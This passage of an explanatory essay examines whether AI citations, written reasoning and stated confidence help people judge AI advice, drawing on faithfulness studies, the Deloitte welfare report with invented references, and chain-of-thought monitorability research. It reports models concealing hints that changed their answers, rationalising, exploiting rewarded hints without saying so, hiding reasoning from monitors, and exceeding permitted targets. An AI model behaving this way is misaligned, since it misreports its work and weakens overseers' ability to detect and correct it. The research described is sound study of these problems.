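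A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cites a source only for its safest sentence, its precision may be perfect while its recall is terrible. If it cites every page on the web for every sentence, the reverse happens. Neither measure depends on whether the cited page is correct, so an answer that accurately repeats a false page can score 100% on both.

Averages can also hide the lack of a citation for the most important claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", which the user already knew, but none for "three months", the information requested.

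### How often citations support the text

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The questions included Google searches, Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Human raters judged the answers, which dated from February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The raters wanted a source for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", so an unsupported sentence may still be true.

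Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). A correlation that strong would be surprising across thousands of individual answers, so it was most likely calculated from the averages of the four engines, which gives only four data points. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text is usually well supported, but often doesn't quite answer the question.

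SourceCheckup, a tool described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether the sources a model cites support each of its medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the finding that working links did not ensure that an answer was fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents first. Full support is a demanding standard for a long answer. If an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 60%. This matters to a patient who acts on the whole answer, though a single unsupported aside may do her no harm.

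The largest recent study of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or wrong attributions. EBU's press release (2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. So at least 11% had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem.

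Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, so the 31% doesn't describe any of the four well. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the others. If all four answered equally many questions, the other three averaged about 17%. The assistants also seem to have improved during 2025. Between two rounds of testing, the share of their answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

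The broadcasters have a stake in these results, because the assistants use their journalism and compete with them for readers. That makes an independent replication desirable, but it can't easily explain why the same journalists found Gemini so much worse than its rivals. All these figures describe products from 2023 and 2025, so they may not hold for the assistants people use now.

### Citing a document without having used it

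Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model could almost certainly have answered without the page, and may have cited it because it matched the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped cause it.

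To test for it, the researchers used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The model received a question and five retrieved passages, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase from that answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. The phrase alone added no facts. They ran the question again to see whether the model would now cite the altered passage.

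The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was chosen at random, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited. Nobody measured what share of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

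The 12% is the clearest of the three results, because adding two stray words to the end of a random passage gives the model no good reason to cite it. The relevant passages were already about the right subject, so the model may have drawn on them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look inside the model, and that adding text might have changed how it produced the answer. They propose altering the relevant fact in the cited document, a more direct test that they did not run. If the model still gives the same answer and cites the same document, the document wasn't the reason for the answer.

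A reader who can judge a cited source herself doesn't need to know whether the model used it, just as a mathematician who can follow a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Whether the model used the source does matter to a patient who can't evaluate a cited drug trial, and to anyone who wants to know what would change the model's answer. If the model would have recommended the drug without the trial, retracting the trial won't change its advice.

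People also cite sources that don't seem to have affected their decisions. The American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment discussed the precedent in their written reasons, although changing the precedent had no detectable effect on their verdicts.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. On 1 July 2025, days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes, according to emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Three links led to missing pages, and several others had stray spaces in the address. The report also contained invented references to books and articles, but these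 had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them.

On 22 August, after a welfare academic had raised concerns, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four works cited in its report for the Australian government. Two were books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had not written them. The third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title, and the journalist said it argued against the position Deloitte had used it to support. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic". Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying the report's errors as AI hallucinations.

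That afternoon Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "The content of each article referenced is accurate". In a letter the same day, it told the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and in no way affected the substance, and it attached replacement citations. Six footnotes had cited various pages of one of the nonexistent Crawford books. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real chapter, which Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the Adams article on welfare with one about Australia's information commissioner.

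Five days later the journalist found a more serious error. The report attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in a case about unlawful welfare debts. The orders contained no such quotation and no paragraph 25 or 26, and the case number the report cited belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

In a letter dated 2 September and released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on OpenAI models to shorten a summary of the case and to complete and format citations. Staff gave the tools a source list and draft citations, then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. DEWR had approved AI for analysing computer code, but according to a DEWR letter of 8 September, Deloitte never told the department that AI had caused the citation errors.

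Deloitte says the consultants had real sources and the software garbled them. The Carney reference fits this account well, since its journal, year and issue were right. The Crawford references fit less well, because it is hard to see how one chapter with three authors became a book by one of them, cited at six different page ranges. The letter doesn't reproduce the draft citations, so an outsider can't tell which footnotes began with a real source and which got one after the journalist called. If Deloitte did add sources after the call, it found documents to fit sentences already written, which is what Wallat and colleagues suspect models do.

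The department checked each footnote. Its notes mostly cover whether documents existed and whether titles, names, dates and links were right, and hardly ever whether the documents supported Deloitte's sentences. It also checked these details inconsistently, flagging the wrong report number for an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes of the final report but accepting it as accurate in two others.

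Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the new version dropped a dozen references to nonexistent works attributed to Crawford and two to a nonexistent paper attributed to a Swedish professor, Björn Regnell. Deloitte also revised its summary of the court case, so the errors extended beyond the footnotes. It maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings.

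Deloitte returned A$97,587, less than a quarter of its fee. The Department of Finance told senators that it had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens were campaigning for tougher penalties on contractors, but the sum they give matches the one in DEWR's letter. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers. The report needed another round of corrections, which DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) dates to 3 February 2026.

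The false references were unusually easy to expose. Crawford knew which books she had written, and anyone could look for paragraph 25 of a court order. Yet seven weeks passed between the final report and the journalist's first query, even though Deloitte had reviewed the report and the department had proofread it. If the report had cited real documents that didn't support its claims, someone would have had to read them to find the errors, which might well have gone unnoticed.

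The bad references didn't make the conclusions false. Deloitte reported undetected defects in the system and could not assure the government that it operated lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that the system had unlawfully cancelled people's payments. But a reader who wanted to rely on Deloitte's legal analysis now had to find other grounds for it.

### Three favourable studies out of ten

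Suppose there are ten equally good studies of a treatment, and only three are favourable. An AI system recommends the treatment, citing only those three and describing them accurately. It may even have relied on them. Its citation precision and recall are both 100%, but the patient gets a badly distorted view of the evidence.

To see how badly, suppose that a study comes out favourable 60% of the time if the treatment works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each favourable study then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 3, and each unfavourable one halves them. Starting from even odds, the patient who sees three favourable studies and the patient who sees all ten should arrive at these odds:

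$$3^3=27 \qquad\qquad 3^3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7\approx 0.21$$

The first patient should be about 96% confident that the treatment works, and the second about 17%. Every citation was accurate, but the omission of seven studies caused this difference.

A more suspicious patient can draw a more accurate conclusion if she knows that ten studies exist and that the system cites three favourable ones whenever it can find three. She can then infer from the citations only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That would happen about 99% of the time if the treatment works and 32% of the time if it doesn't, so she should be about 75% confident that it works. If she knows instead that the system cites every favourable study it finds, she can infer that the other seven were unfavourable and lower her confidence to 17% without reading them. Most patients don't know how many studies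 exist or how the system chooses among them.

A selection of sources can mislead without anyone intending it. In the experiment with Command R+, the search step found 30 passages for each question and gave the model only five, so the model couldn't cite the other 25. If a user asks about the benefits of a treatment, the search may rank passages about benefits highest, and the model will then faithfully summarise a one-sided set.

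None of the studies described above measured selection. Wallat and colleagues list comprehensiveness among the marks of a good citation, but they mean that the key points of an answer should have sources, and the three favourable studies meet that standard. Selection would not be hard to test. Researchers could give a system a collection in which they know the balance of evidence, ask the same question in friendly and hostile wording, and compare its citations with the whole collection. A user can ask how many relevant studies the system found and how many disagreed, but she has to trust the count unless the system lists them all.

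### The adviser who cites nothing

A consultant who recommends the same treatment without naming a study has also selected her evidence, perhaps from papers she happened to read or patients she remembers. Her patient can't see what she included or left out, but can at least ask her. If she names a study, the same four questions apply to it.

Even imperfect citations let a reader estimate how careful the adviser was. If a quarter of an answer's citations don't support their sentences, as in the 2023 audit, a reader who checks five at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one bad one. She can then treat the rest with suspicion. Without citations, she would have nothing comparable to sample. Citations also let one person check for many others. The welfare academic's doubts about Deloitte's footnotes led to corrections for every later reader.

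Cited sources also show what kind of evidence an adviser has used. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of American and Dutch physicians, one doctor said he uses Perplexity because it gives its sources and he can check which ones they are. Doctors can often tell at a glance whether a source is weak or strong, though their patients usually can't.

On the other hand, an invented reference can leave a reader worse off than no reference. A consultant who says "in my experience" makes clear that readers have only her word for it. A footnote to a nonexistent book falsely implies that someone else supports the claim, and readers who don't look it up will give the claim more credit than it deserves. So citations are a reason to trust an AI over an adviser who cites nothing only if somebody checks a sample of them or the provider has a reason to get them right.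 The Australian government plans to give providers such a reason through its contracts. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that new clauses will hold consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI.

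## Does an AI's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Researchers tested cited sources by altering a passage and checking whether the model's citations changed. They test written reasoning in a similar way, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning reflects it. Reasoning is harder to check than a citation, because a patient can't look up the computation that led a model to recommend a drug the way she can look up a clinical trial.

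### Three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds of unfaithful reasoning and match a test to each:

- **Rationalisation.** The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons that fit it, like the officer who disliked an applicant's surname and wrote that the form was late. To test for this, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
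- **Scaffolding.** The model needs to write something in order to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the work. In an extreme case from 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve certain problems by first writing a row of meaningless dots. The test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- **Encoding.** The wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see, as if "big" stood for one digit and "large" for another. Researchers call this steganography. They test for it by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words were doing some of the work.

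A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so any claim that its reasoning is "faithful" should name the test used. Most published faithfulness percentages come from tests that use planted hints.

### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early hint experiments and repeats them on many more models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the feature that had shifted them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model even wrote that it saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using one.

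In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) puts disclosure in the same study at well under 20%, perhaps because the models disclosed some kinds of hint much less often than the average. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

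Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. There were 498 questions, from MMLU and from a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted option.
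4. Give the reasoning to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

These are the results for the five hints that added text to the question:

| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
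| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got into the answer key without permission and found this | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better. The models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating most often, and hints that cited an expert or their own supposed past answer least often. This pattern is bad for people seeking advice, because users are far more likely to tell a chatbot what a professor thinks than to give it a stolen answer key.

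Some of the undisclosed switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth hint only reordered the options, and the models still switched to the target answer 186 times. If the 650 switches in the table's first row include as many chance switches, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5%. This correction is rough because the reordering may itself have influenced some answers.

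A user who sees only a model's final answer misses most of the disclosures in its reasoning. Young searched both texts for words such as "professor" and "grader", which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but brevity could explain much of the gap, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

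*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to the whole method, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's view might lead the model to look harder for arguments for option C and accept one it finds. Its reasoning would then report the argument that persuaded it but leave out why it went looking, much as the shoppers may have correctly reported liking the right-hand stockings best. But the account would still be incomplete, and a patient would want to know the missing part if the "professor" were a drug company's leaflet.

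### Changing the reasoning

If the written steps produce the answer, damaging them should change it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. Young reports that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly between tasks. Šekrst adds that the reasoning of larger and more capable models tended to look less faithful.

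This last result can have innocent explanations. A strong model may not need written steps for an easy question, just as an accountant can add two small numbers without writing anything down. If she then writes out the steps for a client, they aren't false, but changing them wouldn't change her total. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the written steps, because it may have corrected the planted mistake without writing the correction down.

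*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning to steer them away from an answer, such as "Lincoln", that they otherwise gave more than 99% of the time. The inserted thoughts reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom mentioned them in their explanations. They mentioned plausible thoughts more often than extreme ones. Even Qwen3-235B, one of the models more likely to mention inserted thoughts, mentioned extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

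In that experiment, the chain of thought included the cause, but the later explanation left it out. So when a chatbot shows a tidy explanation instead of its raw reasoning, users may be seeing the less informative of the two, even if it is easier to read.

### How far to trust the percentages

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of the hints it used, while Young found 74.8%. Young suggests the gap may be due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

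The scoring method can make a large difference. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A keyword search gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three models to judge the cases without a keyword raised it to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave 69.7%. In the cases involving the Stanford professor, the keyword search with the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor. If a model writes "the professor believes C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, the two methods can disagree, and it isn't obvious which is right.

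Tests that avoid judging the text have problems too. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared several numerical measures on two models, one of which was more faithful by an outside criterion. One measure, based on how much the answer shifts when the reasoning is removed, clearly separated the two models but ranked the less faithful one higher. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run proves little.

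No existing test can settle which measure of faithfulness is right. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current measures as proxies, because nobody has independent knowledge of the model's true reasoning. A thesis from the same line of work, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on others. A developer could therefore advertise a higher faithfulness score without making its model more faithful.

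So the exact rates deserve little weight, and comparisons of rates between studies deserve less. But even by the most generous of Young's three methods, about one in six switched answers came with no acknowledgement of the hint.

### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests stop working as models improve, because fewer hints fool the models. They propose testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers. For example, someone who reads a model's explanation of why it thinks one patient has heart disease should be better at guessing what it will conclude about a similar patient.

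They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real data on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models each predicted the answer to the second case, once after seeing only the first case and its answer, and once after also reading the explanation. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

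$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has added 6 of the 20 points available, an NSG of 30%. Explanations that mislead the predictors on balance score below zero.

All 18 models had an NSG between 11% and 36.5%, which means the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

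To test whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the families, the replacements kept roughly 88 to 95% of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson's onlookers did similarly well with people's reasons. The models' explanations do seem to contain some information about the models that others can't infer from their answers, but most of what makes the explanations useful is common knowledge, such as how age affects heart disease.

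Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The study covers only two-way choices, in which the models had no evident reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

These results are compatible with Young's. A model's explanation may describe quite well how it weighs cholesterol but omit that it deferred to a professor. The explanation is therefore some help to a patient who wants to know how the system would treat a slightly different case, but she should not rely on it to reveal an improper influence.

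### Visible, faithful and monitorable

A monitor is a person or another model that reads a system's reasoning and actions for signs of a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a task. It doesn't need a complete account of how the system works. If a model writes "I'll fake the test result" and then fakes it, the monitor can catch the cheating even if the rest of the reasoning is nonsense. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that read the chain of thought do better in practical settings than those that see only actions.

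Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish three properties in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Reasoning is visible if an observer can read it. It is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline. Their two experiments show why evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others.

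The first was about security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models judged a smaller model's analyses. The jurors were given the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer. Their ratings matched those of human reviewers for 42% of the analyses, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched for 53%. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 that were wrong.

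In one of these, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could cause an overflow by making a program underestimate the space it needed. There was no such danger, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis anyway. Its members couldn't judge the model's reasoning, so reading it didn't help them, however faithful it was.

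The second experiment used the professor hint. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. But the monitor knew the correct answers, and a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even useful.

Both experiments were small, and a better jury might well have spotted the error about null characters. Li and colleagues accept this, but reply that monitorability always depends on the monitor. This also applies to advice, since a chain of thought that a consultant can use may be useless to her patient.

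### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere called the ability to monitor chains of thought new and fragile. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to measure this ability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. They thought the ability could be lost in several ways. One, according to Šekrst, was training that rewards only the final result, which does nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable. Another was training on the reasoning itself, which rewards text that looks good. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that monitorability can also decline when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants.

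Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial fall. It states that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid reasoning in the wording, but stressed that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

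Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the British AI minister's summary that Astra can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. This may matter more to someone taking advice than the tests of evasion. If a model can do more of the work without writing it down, the reader learns less from what it does write, even when nobody has asked it to hide anything.

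Yet Astra behaved better on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. One test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

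The 0% measures what the model did, so it shouldn't depend much on how openly the model reasons. The fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour. If whatever raises them reads the chain of thought, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to see. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Better behaviour reduces the need for monitoring, but a developer still needs some monitoring to know that the good behaviour continues outside the tests. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that reading chains of thought "has no good substitute now".

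Other developers report a milder version of the problem. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but described its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, although its own audits find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Each company uses its own tests, so these statements can't be used to rank the companies' models.

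### Five things developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the same five kinds of information about every major model. They chose these from 21 candidates and checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | Audit of the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Does the model still need written reasoning for hard problems? | All partial |
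| Naturalness, a readability score from 0 to 4 | Can a person follow the text? | All partial |
| Faithfulness, on tests for rationalisation, scaffolding and encoding | Does the text reflect the model's actual reasoning? | All partial |
| Detection, the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Does monitoring work? | All partial |
| Uplift, the monitor's performance with and without the reasoning | Does reading the reasoning help? | All full |

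Davies and Bearman are encouraged that at least one developer has reported on each of the five items, which suggests that all five are feasible. By their own grading, though, no developer has fully disclosed any item except uplift. The evidence that developers would agree to disclose the other four in full is weaker, and the model's design is probably the hardest disclosure to get, because competitors would want to see it.

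The access in the first row matters most, because outsiders need the raw reasoning to check a developer's figures for the other four rows. Developers have already shared internal models, including their raw chains of thought, with the nonprofit evaluator METR under agreed terms.

Disclosure makes a decline public but doesn't stop it. OpenAI published Astra's results, received a good deal of criticism and released the model anyway. The five disclosures are also mainly about catching dangerous behaviour. A patient would find the faithfulness scores, ideally for medical questions, more useful than knowing how often a monitor catches sabotage.

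### Reading the activations

Researchers can also check a model's written reasoning against the activations inside it. Šekrst describes a study in which Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, as nobody could have from the text alone, that it was inventing a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

Li and colleagues had more mixed results. Their probes could detect from a model's activations whether its security analysis contained a given step, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. When they removed one direction from the activations, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random direction. In the professor experiment, seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for its deference all failed. So activations can provide second, independent evidence about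 particular answers, but they can't yet give a patient or a regulator a readable account of why a model made its decision. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have.

### Checking the reasons themselves

A defender of AI advisers can reply that much of this doesn't matter when someone can check the reasons on their merits, as a mathematician can check a proof or an accountant a tax calculation. In some cases software can do the checking, or can guarantee that the written steps produce the answer. Young describes a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. Because the answer comes from the program, anyone who reads the program knows how the system got it, though not why the model wrote that program.

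This is a good reply, and it gives an AI that shows its work a real advantage over an expert who only announces a result, but it depends on someone being able to check the work. The jury had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, and still failed to catch most of the faulty analyses. Two human experts who labelled one model's analyses agreed only moderately. A calculation can also be correct line by line but start from the wrong figures, or leave out a cost the client would have wanted included.

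The reply is much weaker for decisions that leave room for discretion, because there are good reasons on both sides. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The principle is respectable, and a philosopher checking the answer on its merits would have had no grounds to reject it. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

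Explanations also helped least with such questions. Across all the models, they gave 43% of the possible improvement in predicting diabetes diagnoses but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. The researchers built the dilemmas differently from the other cases, which may explain part of the gap.

Suppose a housing authority's AI system can make discretionary hardship payments, and it refuses a tenant one because she "could reasonably have planned for the expense". That reason may be sound, but the system could still have paid another tenant who had planned no better. The authority could check for such inconsistency by running her case again with an irrelevant detail changed, but the tenant can't, because she has only the refusal letter.

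## Do people judge AI advice better when they see confidence, sources and reasons?

People rely on an adviser appropriately when they accept its advice if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Counting how often they follow the advice can't show whether they are doing this. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people answer the questions with its help, first without explanations and then with them:

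| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in rates | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 points | 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points | 94 |

People have become much worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but a company could still report the rise from 70 to 94 as a gain in trust.

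They still get more questions right. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so their score rises from 70 to 78, but they would have scored 80 by accepting every answer. The explanations helped by making people defer to an AI that is usually right, and a label with the words "right 80% of the time" might have worked just as well.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the AI. If it is right a share $a$ of the time, and people accept a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, they will answer correctly a share

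$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

of the time. The explanations raise $r$ by 0.20 and $w$ by 0.40, so they improve the score only if $a$ is above two thirds. With an AI that is right half the time, the score would fall from 62.5% to 52.5%. The stakes matter too. Even with the better AI, the explanations do more harm than good if acting on a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

In several of the experiments below, the AI was wrong about half the time, so almost anything that makes people more sceptical improves their scores. A fairer measure of judgement is the difference between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, which doesn't directly depend on how often the AI is right.

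### How readers respond to stated confidence

A model can have useful information about its own accuracy that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, with people's estimates of its accuracy. Each participant saw the model's answers and explanations for 40 questions, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

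The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the AI was right far more often than it was. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. General optimism can't explain the readers' low AUROC, because AUROC measures how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, not whether they are too high overall.

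In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, regardless of the models' internal confidence. Readers' estimates were higher when the wording was more confident. When the researchers analysed only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. This selection simulates an AI that reports its confidence accurately, but the experiment didn't test readers with such an AI.

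Even in this subset, people did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer when they doubted the AI's. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. An accurate "I'm not sure" is therefore most useful to someone who can get an answer elsewhere, such as a patient who can call her consultant.

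Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
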